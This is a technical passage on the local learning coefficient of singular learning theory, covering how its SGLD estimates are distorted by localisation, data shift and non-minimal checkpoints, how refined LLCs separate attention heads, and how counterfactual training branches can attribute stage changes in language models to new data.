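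$$\Delta w = -\frac{\delta}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla\ell(w;B) + \gamma\,(w-w^*)\Big) + \xi, \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\delta I),$$

where $\delta$ is the step size and $B$ is a fresh batch. The gradient term lowers the loss, as in training. The $\gamma$ term pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint, and the random noise $\xi$ keeps them from settling. Averaging the batch losses along the path gives the expectation in the estimator.

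Lau and colleagues set $\beta = 1/\log n$, following the theory. Hoogland and colleagues found this impractical for large $n$, because the step size must be so small that the gradient overwhelms the noise. They replaced $n/\log n$ with $m/\log m$, where $m$ is the batch size (not the exponent above). For their two-layer language model, $m$ was 100, which gives $n\beta = 21.7$, and $\gamma$ was also 100. At every checkpoint they ran 20 separate chains of 200 steps, which took about 200 GPU hours for the whole run. To smooth the curve, they reused the same batches and random noise at every checkpoint. This made their sampling data a fixed probe, so new sampling data cannot have caused the changes in their LLC curve.

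### Marking stages on the curve

Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve lightly, computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and placed a stage boundary wherever the slope came close to zero. In the language model, the estimated LLC rose by 26.4 in LM1 and 22.5 in LM2, fell by 1.6 in LM3, and rose by 8.6 and 1.8 in the last two stages. The curve therefore changes direction at the start and end of LM3, but only levels off briefly between LM1 and LM2.

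The rule rests on the same Bayesian trade-off that Carroll and colleagues used to explain why their transformers temporarily behaved like ridge regression. On this view, the model stays at one solution during a plateau, then moves to the next. Falls in the LLC are harder to explain than rises because the standard examples of such moves involve increasing complexity.

The curve can still reveal changes that barely show in the loss. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer on a regression task in which every sequence required a new set of coefficients. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its estimated LLC fell by 56, while its loss fell by only 0.12, compared with 2.21 in the previous stage. Meanwhile, a large share of the weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero, and the model became worse at handling unusually large inputs. The researchers conjecture that this collapse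 in the weights explains part of the fall in the LLC. They call their evidence for a link between the LLC and development suggestive, and leave causation to later work.

### The same weights on different data

The loss in the definition is an average over some distribution of data, so the LLC can change while the weights stay fixed. Consider the linear model $y = ax_1 + bx_2$ with noise of variance 1, and suppose that $a$ and $b$ already have their true values, $a_0$ and $b_0$. Apart from a constant, the average loss near this point is

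$$L(a,b) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((a-a_0)x_1 + (b-b_0)x_2\big)^2\Big].$$

If $x_2$ is zero in every example, $b$ disappears from the loss and only $a$ contributes, so the LLC is 1/2. Once $x_2$ varies independently of $x_1$, a wrong value of $b$ also raises the loss, and the LLC is 1. It would stay at 1/2 if $x_2$ were always a fixed multiple of $x_1$, because a change in $a$ could then compensate for any change in $b$.

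In this example, the model's LLC doubles even though its weights are the same and its predictions are the best possible on both kinds of data. The new value is correct, because the new data constrains a weight that the old data left free. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) states more generally that a change in the data distribution changes the LLC at each minimum. A language model's LLC could rise in a similar way if some of its weights mattered only for German text and German then entered the stream. In the terms used here, that rise would be a measurement change.

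### A distortion from the localisation setting

The estimate can also move when the true LLC does not. For a single weight with the loss $hw^2/2$, the true LLC is 1/2 whatever the curvature $h$. The samples follow a bell curve whose variance is $1/(n\beta h + \gamma)$, so the estimator gives

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\cdot\frac{h}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n\beta h+\gamma} = \frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}.$$

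With $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 100$, the estimate is 0.25 at $h=1$ and 0.40 at $h=4$. The localisation term keeps the samples so close to the checkpoint that a shallow direction looks partly flat. In the model $y=ax_1$, the curvature $h$ is the average of $x_1^2$, so doubling the inputs raises $h$ from 1 to 4. The estimated LLC of a frozen model would rise by 60 per cent, although its true LLC had not changed.

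The two effects can occur together. Suppose that $x_1$ has variance 1 throughout, and that $x_2$, independent of it, begins to appear in a growing share of the examples, also with variance 1 where it appears. With the same settings the results are:

| Share of examples with $x_2$ | True LLC | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.255 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.295 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.42 |
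| 100% | 1 | 0.50 |

The true LLC jumps as soon as $x_2$ has any chance of appearing, whereas the estimate increases with $x_2$'s share of the data. If the mixture changed gradually and then settled, an LLC curve estimated on the incoming data would rise and level off. The plateau rule would then mark a stage boundary, even if the weights had never changed.

In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, a quadratic direction with a curvature of 1 would have contributed only 0.09 to the estimate instead of 0.5. This may partly explain why the estimated LLC rose by only about 58 over the run, even though the model has 3.4 million weights. The shrinkage does little harm if it stays constant, but curvatures can change both during training and when the data changes.

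An experiment with polynomials may show this distortion. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to inputs from three ranges. Every estimate fell below the theoretical value of half the degree, and narrower ranges gave lower estimates. A likely explanation is that some coefficients have almost no effect on a narrow range. For inputs no larger than 0.5, $x^{20}$ never exceeds one millionth, so the estimator treats its coefficient as almost unconstrained. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different polynomials become identical on a narrow range, which would lower the true LLC, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. The datasets contained only 500 points, which leaves some exactly flat directions at the highest degrees, but this applies to all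 three ranges and cannot explain the difference between them.

### When the checkpoint is not at a minimum

The definition requires $w^*$ to be a local minimum, but a checkpoint may no longer be near one after the data changes. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) ties the interpretation of the estimate to a local minimum of whichever loss function is used to compute it. Suppose the true value of $a$ in $y=ax_1$ moves by 0.2, with $h=1$ and the same sampler settings as before. The sampler drifts towards the new optimum, where the loss is lower than at the checkpoint, and the estimate falls from 0.25 to −1.25, even though a true LLC cannot be negative. Raising $\gamma$ to 10,000 would bring the −1.25 up to about −0.03 but would also reduce the original 0.25 to 0.005.

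Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, found the same problem in five small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. After one pass through the data, or epoch, the standard estimate averaged −3,161. It became positive after epoch 8 and reached 253 at epoch 40 and 373 at epoch 100. When Cai used the lowest loss the sampler had visited as the reference, instead of the loss at the checkpoint, the estimate fell over training from 235 to 117 and then to 91. The choice of reference therefore determined whether the networks appeared to grow more complex or simpler, even though the samples were identical.

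These networks improved quickly at first, and their training loss fell from 0.79 at epoch 1 to 0.07 at epoch 40, so early failures are not surprising. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training when the localisation is strong enough, so Cai's negative values are not inevitable. Similar values could still appear at checkpoints saved soon after an abrupt shift, if the LLC is computed on the new data.

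Cai also tested an estimator that uses the variance of the losses along the sampler's path instead of their average, so it needs no reference loss. Cai computed each loss from small batches, and noise from these batches made up 77.5 per cent of the measured variance at epoch 40. The curve fell between epochs 40 and 100 before Cai subtracted this noise, but rose in all five networks afterwards. Batch noise does not inflate the standard estimator like this because it mostly cancels in an average. The corrected curve still depended on the localisation. The average late rise was 5.5 with the tightest of four settings and 101 with one of the looser ones. Cai tested only one type of network on one dataset, so the size of these effects may not carry over to language models.

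### Does the LLC reflect real structure?

The estimator performs best on models whose LLC is known from theory. Lau and colleagues tested it on one such class, deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in succession, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. Lakkapragada ran a similar test with two matrices and 100 inputs, where the product had at most rank $r$ and the theoretical LLC is $100r - 0.5r^2$. A curve fitted to the estimates had the terms $87.3r - 0.43r^2$, which is the right shape but roughly 13 per cent too low.

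Such networks are much simpler than a transformer, whose true LLC nobody knows. Lau and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only relative values for the image-recognition network ResNet18, and only between models that share the same context. A difference of 20 between two checkpoints may be meaningful even if both estimates are wrong, as long as both are distorted about equally.

Stronger evidence comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to generalise, often abruptly. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime. They estimated the LLC from the training examples alone and averaged the results over 100 seeds. While accuracy on the training examples stayed essentially constant, the LLC rose to a peak and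 then declined as accuracy on held-out examples increased sharply. Because the training data was fixed, the changes in the LLC must have come from the weights or from sampling noise, which would largely average out over 100 seeds.

Cullen and colleagues also derived a formula for the LLC of the final solution, $\tfrac12 K(3p-1)$, where $K$ is the network's width and $p$ the prime. The estimates rose linearly with both, as the formula predicts. After the network had fully generalised, the LLC kept falling while a standard measure of total curvature began to rise. The estimate therefore reflects more than average curvature, despite its sensitivity to $h$.

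Wang and Murfet used the LLC to influence what a network learned. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two rules fitted perfectly. One rule checks that the brackets are correctly nested, and the other only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The theory predicts a preference for the solution with the lower LLC when two have the same loss. The researchers reweighted the training examples to raise the LLC of one solution relative to the other, which changed the share of models that learned each rule. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they derived the intervention from the LLC beforehand. But reweighting also changes the gradients, so a different account of training might predict the same result.

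The main complaint against the LLC is that it is too noisy to use alone, and Lakkapragada's experiments give this some support. The theory combines loss and LLC into a quantity called free energy, and Lakkapragada tested whether the change in free energy could predict how long a transition takes. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked, and among these the relation had the expected direction but explained little of the variation. In a second experiment, with tiny networks that compress sparse features, the direction depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions. These results may be partly due to the proposed law or the dating of the transitions rather than the LLC. Still, a pattern that is clear in the average of 100 seeds may not help much in dating a stage in a single run.

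The sampler's settings can also make an LLC estimate unreliable. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared ordinary SGLD with a version that adapts the step size for each weight. When the steps were too large, the adaptive version failed visibly, returning no valid number, while ordinary SGLD could return a plausible but wrong one with no obvious sign of failure. The adaptive version also gave more consistent LLC curves across step sizes, which is a good reason to prefer it.

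For the other settings, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) narrowed the range by requiring the sampler to reproduce known LLCs in deep linear networks. That check only works for models whose LLC is already known. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) instead tried many combinations on several checkpoints and judged them mainly from plots of the sampler's loss. Such plots can reveal a diverging chain but not the shrinkage from $\gamma$, because a chain held too close to the checkpoint looks stable.

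The complaint therefore applies to a single LLC curve from a single run, but not to the LLC in general. A turning point deserves attention if it persists under reasonable changes to $\gamma$ and the step size, recurs in other seeds, and coincides with a change in some independent measurement, such as the loss on repeated random tokens. The independent measurement also helps with interpretation, because the LLC doesn't show which skill or circuit has changed.

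Researchers can check for measurement change by estimating the LLC of one frozen checkpoint on the data from each period. Because the weights are fixed, any change beyond sampling noise must come from the data or from the estimator's response to it. If this curve has the same bend as the curve from the training run, the bend in the training curve is not evidence that the model developed. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the same data, batches and noise for every checkpoint. Refined versions of the LLC also let them choose both the data and the weights to examine.

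## Restrict the learning coefficient to chosen data and chosen weights

The LLC of a whole model summarizes millions of weights in one number, so a bend in its curve at step 7,000 does not show which part of the network changed or which kind of text the change concerns. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced two restrictions that narrow this down. The *weight-refined LLC* varies only one component's weights, such as those of a single attention head, and freezes the rest. The *data-refined LLC* uses the loss on a chosen data distribution instead of the training distribution. Researchers can apply both at once.

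### How the restrictions work

Let $w^*=(u^*,v^*)$ be a checkpoint, where $v^*$ contains the weights of the chosen component $V$ and $u^*$ contains all the others. For a chosen distribution $q'$, let $\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)$ be the volume of settings $v$ near $v^*$ that satisfy

$$L\big((u^*,v),q'\big)-L\big((u^*,v^*),q'\big)<\epsilon .$$

The refined LLC is then

$$\lambda(w^*;V,q')=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\,\log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)}{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon/2)} .$$

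This equals the ordinary LLC if $V$ includes every weight and $q'$ is the training distribution. The definition assumes that no small change to the component alone would lower the loss on $q'$.

In the linear model $y=ax_1+bx_2$ from the previous section, the LLC rose from 1/2 to 1 when $x_2$, which had always been zero, began to vary independently. The LLC stays at 1/2 if only $a$ may vary, but rises from 0 to 1/2 if only $b$ may vary. These refined values show that the new constraint is on $b$.

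To estimate a refined LLC, Wang and colleagues change the SGLD sampler in two ways. They update only the weights in $V$, and they draw every batch from $q'$:

$$\Delta v=-\frac{\delta}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla_v\,\ell\big((u^*,v);B'\big)+\gamma\,(v-v^*)\Big)+\xi_V,\qquad \Delta u=0,\qquad B'\sim q' .$$

The noise $\xi_V$ also acts only on the component. The rest of the estimator stays the same, with both losses computed on $q'$. The researchers set $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$ and ran four chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint.

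The LLCs of separate components do not generally add up to the LLC of the whole model. If $x_2$ is always a fixed multiple of $x_1$, the sum is too high, because $a$ and $b$ each have an LLC of 1/2 but their joint LLC is also 1/2. The sum can also be too low. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a model with output $a+b-ab$ and target 1. At $a=b=1$, changing either number alone has no effect, so each has an LLC of 0, but their joint LLC is 1/2. Two attention heads that back each other up may therefore both look unconstrained, and a researcher who suspects this should measure them as a group.

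### Telling attention heads apart

Wang and colleagues applied the refined LLCs to the same training run in which Hoogland and colleagues had marked the stages LM1 to LM5. The network has two layers with eight attention heads each. Each head's label gives its layer and its position in that layer, both counted from zero, so head 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer.

The researchers first sorted the heads by behaviour, without using the LLC. They looked at where each head attended, then applied mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many texts. The tokens whose loss rises most under ablation indicate what the head contributes. They found two previous-token heads and one head that attended almost entirely to the current token in the first layer, and two induction heads in the second. The remaining eleven heads predict common sequences of tokens, usually three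 or four long and sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent ... from", so the researchers called them multigram heads.

They then clustered the heads with a standard method, using each head's LLC curves for the Pile and for program code together. The clusters largely matched the behavioural types. The main exception was a multigram head in the first layer that had attended to spaces early in training and tended to fall outside the main multigram cluster. In the second layer, multigram heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher final LLCs, while the induction heads, which follow a simple rule, had lower ones.

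This is modest evidence, since each layer has only eight curves. The researchers chose the number of clusters by eye after the usual measures of cluster quality had not worked well. However, they also trained three more models with different seeds, and most of the new models' heads were sorted correctly using the clusters fitted to the first run. In some of the new runs, the whole-model LLC did not fall where LM3 should have been, but the LLCs of the multigram heads always began to fall after LM2. Component curves may therefore show a recurring change that does not appear in the whole-model curve.

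### Two induction heads that differ on code

At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same LLC on the Pile. Wang and colleagues then measured every head's LLC on code from GitHub. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so they expected it to constrain the induction heads more and the multigram heads less. The results matched both predictions, and the two induction heads now differed, with the LLC of head 1:6 well above that of head 1:7.

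Ablation supported the difference between the two heads. The tokens that depended most on head 1:6 tended to involve punctuation and special characters, while those that depended most on head 1:7 were less syntactic. The code curves also suggested that head 1:7 formed several thousand steps before head 1:6. To check this, the researchers ablated each head separately and tracked the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. With head 1:7 ablated, this score dropped when head 1:6's curve peaked, and with head 1:6 ablated, it dropped when head 1:7's curve peaked.

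Most other kinds of text were less informative. When the researchers computed the LLC of the whole model on children's stories, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and several languages, most of the curves looked like the original shifted up or down. Among the scientific fields, mathematics abstracts gave the highest LLCs, followed by computer science, physics and economics. So if a stream moved from economics to mathematics, the LLC on incoming data would rise even with frozen weights. The dip that marks LM3 also flattened on some datasets and began about 1,000 steps earlier on others. The researchers attribute these differences more to a change in the sampler's settings than to the data.

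### A circuit found with a one-layer model

The data for a refined LLC can also come from another model. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer with only one layer, which can learn simple multigrams but not patterns that require two layers to work together. They then replaced the usual loss with the average of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,f_w(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

over preceding texts $s$. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the two-layer model's predictions $f_w$ depart from the one-layer model's predictions $M$, and it is zero if they are identical. A component with a high LLC on this loss should contain a lot of information about simple multigrams.

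Early in training, these curves resembled those for the Pile. During LM3, the LLCs of the multigram heads in the first layer began to fall, while those in the second layer kept rising. This was surprising because ablation indicated that the first-layer heads were still mainly involved in predicting multigrams. The researchers suspected that these heads were losing some simple sequences and starting to help the second layer predict more complex ones.

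They tested this in several ways. At step 8,500, ablating head 0:7 mostly affected the endings of words such as "transformation". By the end of training, it affected brackets and quotation marks instead, much like ablating head 1:5 in the second layer. They then used path patching to isolate the connection between the layers, computing head 1:5's output with the first-layer multigram heads ablated and inserting only that output into an otherwise normal run. On sentences with nested brackets, the loss rose at about the time the heads' roles should have changed. On sentences without nesting, the intervention also hurt predictions during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training.

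The weights also show that, during LM4, the multigram heads in the second layer came to read more strongly from the outputs of those in the first. Together with the ablations, this is reasonable evidence for what the researchers call the multigram circuit, which the LLC curves alone would not have established. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, a podcast interview with Filan, Hoogland likewise said that the apparent movement of information between layers can prompt a search, and that ablation is the way to verify the result.

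### Where and on which data, but not why

Weight refinement specifies where in the network a constraint lies, and data refinement specifies the data for which it exists. Neither identifies the cause of a change, so the weight-refined LLC is not a measure of intrinsic development and the data-refined LLC is not a measure of data-driven change, despite what their names suggest.

Wang and colleagues' run shows why data refinement cannot separate data-driven change from intrinsic development. The model trained on a fixed subset of the Pile throughout, yet its LLCs on code changed, and they changed differently for different heads. With that subset as the reference distribution, all of these changes count as intrinsic development, because the distribution never shifted. If code had entered the stream at the start of LM4, the same curves would have looked like a response to it.

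The researchers suggest that head 1:6 "may have been significantly influenced by code". Its high LLC on code shows only that the loss on code is sensitive to the head's weights. The head could have acquired this sensitivity from code in the Pile or from other text with a similar structure, such as tables or web addresses. Finding out would require training a model on the Pile with the code removed.

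A weight-refined LLC can also change while the component's own weights stay the same. Suppose a model computes $y=abx$ and the correct answer is $2x$. While $a=0$, the value of $b$ does not affect the output, so the LLC of $b$ is 0. If $a$ then grows to 1 while $b$ stays at 2, the LLC of $b$ rises to 1/2. The curve for $b$ would correctly show a new constraint on $b$, although only $a$ changed.

Ji and colleagues measured how much this matters in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They used the Fisher trace, which measures how sharply a model's predictions change when a component's weights change. The LLC estimate is roughly proportional to the Fisher trace when $\gamma$ is large compared with $n\beta$ times the curvature. For pairs of checkpoints about 6,000 steps apart, they built hybrid models by taking each of three groups of weights from either checkpoint: the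 component's own weights, the earlier layers, and the rest of the network. This let them divide the change in the Fisher trace among the three groups.

Across 33 components, a component's own weights accounted for only 21 per cent of the change, earlier layers for 35 per cent, and the remaining weights, mainly in later layers, for 44 per cent. Late in training the trace typically rose, even though the component's own weights alone would have lowered it. The hybrids are somewhat artificial, because their parts never trained together, but the result is a strong reason not to treat a component's curve as a record of its own development.

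### A proposed protocol for a changing stream

No published study appears to use refined LLCs on a stream whose distribution changes. Hoogland told Filan in 2024 that his group was only starting to study how a model's geometry changes with the evaluation data. The protocol below is therefore a proposal that nobody seems to have tested.

This method estimates each component's LLC at every checkpoint on a fixed sample of old data, a fixed sample of new data and a held-out sample of whatever the stream contains at that step. It also records the loss on each sample. The measurements start well before the drift and use the same sampler settings and random noise throughout. In *From Global to Local*, the curve for one attention head took about 15 minutes on one specialised processor. At that rate, 16 heads and three kinds of data would take about 12 hours.

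| Old data | New data | Current data | What it suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat | Moves | Measurement change | The stream contains material that neither fixed sample covers |
| Moves | Moves the same way | Moves | A change in the component's general role, possibly intrinsic | New data taught the model something useful for both kinds of text |
| Flat | Moves | Moves as new data enters | Specialisation to the new data, possibly shift-induced | The component would have specialised anyway, as head 1:6 did on fixed data |
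| Moves | Flat | Moves until new data dominates | Reorganisation or forgetting of old material | The same reorganisation would have occurred on old data |
| Falls | Rises | Depends on the mixture | A shift of the component from old material to new | The checkpoint is moving away from a minimum on old data and towards one on new data |

For example, suppose a head has an LLC of 12 on old data and 15 on new data before the drift, and 12 on old data and 18 on new data afterwards. The LLC on current data rises from 12 to 18, but the old weights already give 15 on the new data, so half of the rise requires no change in the weights. The other half appears only on the new data, which suggests specialisation, but it is unclear whether the drift caused it.

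The curve for current data may move even if only the proportions of the stream change. Ji and colleagues prove that, when the loss is the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, two distributions give the same true LLC if no example is more than a fixed number of times as common in one as in the other. A change from 90 per cent English and 10 per cent German to the reverse meets this condition. The estimate can still change, as it did in the linear model when $x_2$ became more common, but the fixed samples avoid this problem.

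Timing can sometimes rule out a cause. If a component's LLC on new data starts to rise 1,000 steps before any new data enters the stream, the new data cannot have started the rise. Smoothing can make a change appear earlier than it was, so this comparison needs the unsmoothed curve. A rise that starts after the new data enters is much weaker evidence about the cause, since the timing may be a coincidence.

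Comparing each component with the others also helps. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that the Fisher traces of different components followed similar paths, with a median rank correlation of 0.91 between pairs. A change in one head's LLC may therefore reflect a model-wide trend. Subtracting the median curve of all the heads would make any change specific to that head easier to see.

### How large the error is away from a minimum

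The previous section showed that the estimate can turn negative at a checkpoint that is not at a minimum. Such checkpoints are hard to avoid on a drifting stream. Just after a switch to German, for instance, changing the weights of nearly any component could lower the loss on German text.

Ji and colleagues work through the simplest case, the loss $L(w)=(w-b)^2/2$ with the checkpoint at $w=0$. With $b=1$ and $n\beta=\gamma=100$, the samples centre on 0.5 with a variance of 0.005, so their average loss is $(0.25+0.005)/2=0.1275$. The loss at the checkpoint is 0.5, which gives

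$$\hat\lambda=100\times(0.1275-0.5)=-37.25 .$$

For a quadratic loss with curvature $h$, let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the component could still lower the loss. The estimate is then

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}\;-\;n\beta\,\Delta\left[1-\Big(\frac{\gamma}{n\beta h+\gamma}\Big)^2\right].$$

The first term is the estimate at the minimum. The second is the error from being away from the minimum, and it is at most $n\beta\,\Delta$. In the example, $\Delta=0.5$ and the error is 37.5. A $\Delta$ of 0.0033 nats would be enough to reduce the estimate to zero.

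This error can look exactly like learning. Suppose that, at $n\beta=30$, retraining one head alone could lower the loss on German by 0.3 nats just after the switch but by only 0.02 nats later. The error could then shrink from as much as 9 to at most 0.6, which would raise the head's estimated LLC on German by about 8 even if the head's complexity stayed the same. If the model forgot some English meanwhile, the estimate on English would fall, and the two curves together would match the last row of the table.

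A similar error may have affected the search for the multigram circuit. As the two-layer model surpassed the one-layer model, it probably moved away from a minimum of the divergence between their predictions. Some of the fall in the first-layer heads' LLCs may therefore be an artefact. The ablations and path patching do not depend on the LLC, so they would still be evidence for the circuit.

To check for this error, a researcher can estimate $\Delta$ directly by copying the checkpoint, training only the component on fresh data from the same source as the fixed sample, and recording how far the loss falls. Multiplying that drop by $n\beta$ gives a rough upper limit on the error. A movement of 3 in the curve means little if the limit changed by 5 over the same period. Looking for negative values is not enough, because an error of 5 can turn an estimate of 20 into 15, which still looks plausible.

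As another check, Hoogland and colleagues plot the running estimate after every sampler step, separately for each chain. These plots show which chains diverge, have not settled, or escape from the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. An estimate that keeps sinking suggests that the sampler is finding lower losses.

Even at a true minimum, the estimate can turn negative if a chain moves into a region of lower loss. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger $\gamma$, but the first two may explore too little, and a large $\gamma$ can outweigh the loss. In severe cases they recommend keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10, and reducing the step size while lengthening the chain until the loss levels off.

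Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how far the predictions move from the checkpoint's predictions on the same inputs. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and cannot be negative, so the checkpoint is always a minimum. But the LLC now reflects how tightly the model's current behaviour constrains the weights, whether that behaviour is good or bad. A model that predicts German poorly could have a high value, so the ordinary loss on the same data must accompany the curve.

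That correction does not keep the sampler close to the checkpoint. In Pythia-1B, ordinary SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical magnitude and changed the model's predictions. When the researchers strengthened the localisation enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected little besides the localisation. Their main measurements therefore use only samples that change the predictions by at most 0.02 nats and meet similar limits on loss, accuracy and distance. Recording how much the predictions change along each chain would show whether a refined LLC from another large model is local.

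### Which comparisons to trust

Wang and colleagues believe that their estimates order the heads correctly by true LLC, but they do not claim that the values are accurate in absolute terms. In support, the final ordering of their heads was close to the ordering by resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different text.

Ji and colleagues' SGLD runs provide indirect support. Averaging only the last 60 steps of each chain, instead of all of them, typically made the estimates almost twice as large but barely changed the ranking of the components, with a median correlation of 0.994. The ranking could still be wrong despite being stable under this choice.

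Localisation can reverse the order of two components' LLC estimates. With Wang and colleagues' settings, a quadratic direction contributes 0.065 to the estimate if its curvature is 1, and 0.47 if its curvature is 100. A component with ten shallow directions would therefore score 0.65, and one with two steep directions would score 0.94, although their true LLCs are 5 and 1. Carroll and colleagues used the same $n\beta$ but a $\gamma$ of only 0.01. With their settings, each shallow direction would contribute almost its full 0.5, and the order would be correct. Weaker localisation gives the sampler more room to leave the neighbourhood, and Carroll and colleagues discarded the first 2,500 of the 4,000 steps in each chain to let the sampler settle.

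The protocol compares the same head at different times, when the curvature may have changed, and on different data, where the inputs may have a different scale. A correct ordering of heads at one checkpoint is therefore not enough. Comparisons over time on one fixed sample are the safest, and a researcher should repeat them with several values of $\gamma$. Differences in LLC between the old and new samples are harder to interpret. If a head has an LLC of 15 on code and 12 on prose, the gap may reflect curvature rather than the number of constrained directions.

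A component can also change while its curve stays flat. If a component's output is $s\theta$, its LLC with respect to $\theta$ is 1/2 for every positive $s$, but the effect of removing the output grows with $s^2$. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found signs of this among 26 components they had identified as part of a bracket-matching circuit. An estimate based on the number of constrained directions hardly followed changes in the effect of ablating these components, with a median correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.47 for the other 118 components. The researchers suggest that the circuit components grew stronger along directions the data had already constrained. Ablating each component at every checkpoint, on the same fixed samples, would catch this kind of growth.

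## Estimate what would have happened on unchanged data

To tell whether a model would have changed without the new data, a researcher needs an estimate of $w'_t$, the weights from an undisturbed run. Neither a fixed probe nor a refined LLC provides one. The most direct approach is to do that run. When this would take too much compute, the researcher can extrapolate the undisturbed run's loss from a fitted formula, or use only the existing run to compare texts the model trained on with similar texts it did not train on.

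### Running the old data alongside the stream

A counterfactual branch has to start from a checkpoint saved before the shift, and the researcher measures the branch and the actual run on the same probes. The two runs should differ only in their data, so they need the same learning rate at each step and the same optimiser state at the checkpoint. The usual optimisers for language models scale each update using running averages of past gradients, but a published checkpoint often contains only the weights. A branch that starts without the averages has to rebuild them, which the original run did not have to do at that point. The fair comparison is then between two new runs from the checkpoint, one on old data and one on the stream, both started without the averages.

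The old data should be text the model has not yet seen, because a model that sees a text twice may start to memorise it. Large experiments do not always meet this condition. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* includes a branch that continues on the Pile after 300 billion tokens of the Pile. The Pile has about 330 billion tokens, so at least 70 billion of the branch's first 100 billion tokens must have been repeats. To avoid repeats, developers have to set old data aside before the shift. A branch of 5,000 steps at 4 million tokens per step needs 20 billion tokens.

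When the data drifts gradually, the branch should start before the first new text enters the stream, even if the change only becomes obvious later. Both runs can use identical batches until the new text arrives, which removes one source of noise.

Runs on unchanged data also differ from one another, so one branch is not enough. Suppose the final loss varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. With three runs on the stream and three on old data, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $0.01\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.008. A difference of 0.02 would be 2.4 standard errors, which is less than the 2.8 that a conventional 5 per cent test requires with so few runs. The repeats also all start from the same checkpoint, so they do not test whether a model with other initial weights would respond the same way.

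*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) reports experiments of this kind on models learning to handle longer texts. The researchers ran each training path three times from the same checkpoint and averaged the results. Averaging suits a smooth loss curve, but it can hide a stage, since three sharp drops at different steps average to a gentle slope. Separate curves are better for finding when a stage occurs.

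The extra compute depends mostly on the length of the branches. For a full run of 100,000 steps, three old-data branches and two extra runs on the stream, each of 5,000 steps, add 25 per cent to the training compute.

### Comparing the two runs

Suppose the loss on repeated random tokens drops sharply some time after the shift. If it also drops at about the same step in the old-data branches, the change is intrinsic relative to the old distribution. The shared learning-rate schedule may still have triggered it. If the learning rate began to fall just before the drop, another pair of runs at a constant rate would show whether the decay mattered.

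If the drop occurs only on the stream, the new data caused it, at least within the length of the branch. A change that would have come later on the old data would give the same result. When Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on 64 tasks, the loss on new tasks began to rise only after 9,200 steps, so a branch covering the first 5,000 steps of training would have missed the rise. The safest claim is that the change did not occur on the old data within the number of steps tested.

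The drop may also occur in both, but at different times. For example, it might come at steps 6,900, 7,400 and 8,000 in the three runs on the stream, and at steps 8,200, 9,000 and 9,700 in the old-data branches. If the shift had no effect on timing, all three stream runs would drop first in only one of 20 equally likely orderings. With four runs on each side, the chance of the same separation would be one in 70. Because the drop also happens on old data, only its earlier timing counts as shift-induced.

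If a stage appears only in the old-data branches, the new data has prevented or postponed it. Such a stage is easy to overlook because nothing in the log of the actual run would lead anyone to look for it.

### Re-warming the learning rate

Researchers have already used branches to correct one common mistake, which is to blame new data for a rise in the loss on old data. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training and raise it again, or "re-warm" it, when they continue on a new dataset. The rise in loss therefore follows both a change of data and a change of learning rate.

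*Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* tested this in 2023 by re-warming a model with 410 million weights while it kept training on the Pile. The Pile loss rose anyway. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* repeated the test with a model of similar size, which had finished its first phase at a learning rate of 0.00003. The largest rises in Pile loss were:

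| Learning rate after re-warming | Continuing on the Pile | Moving to SlimPajama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.0006 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

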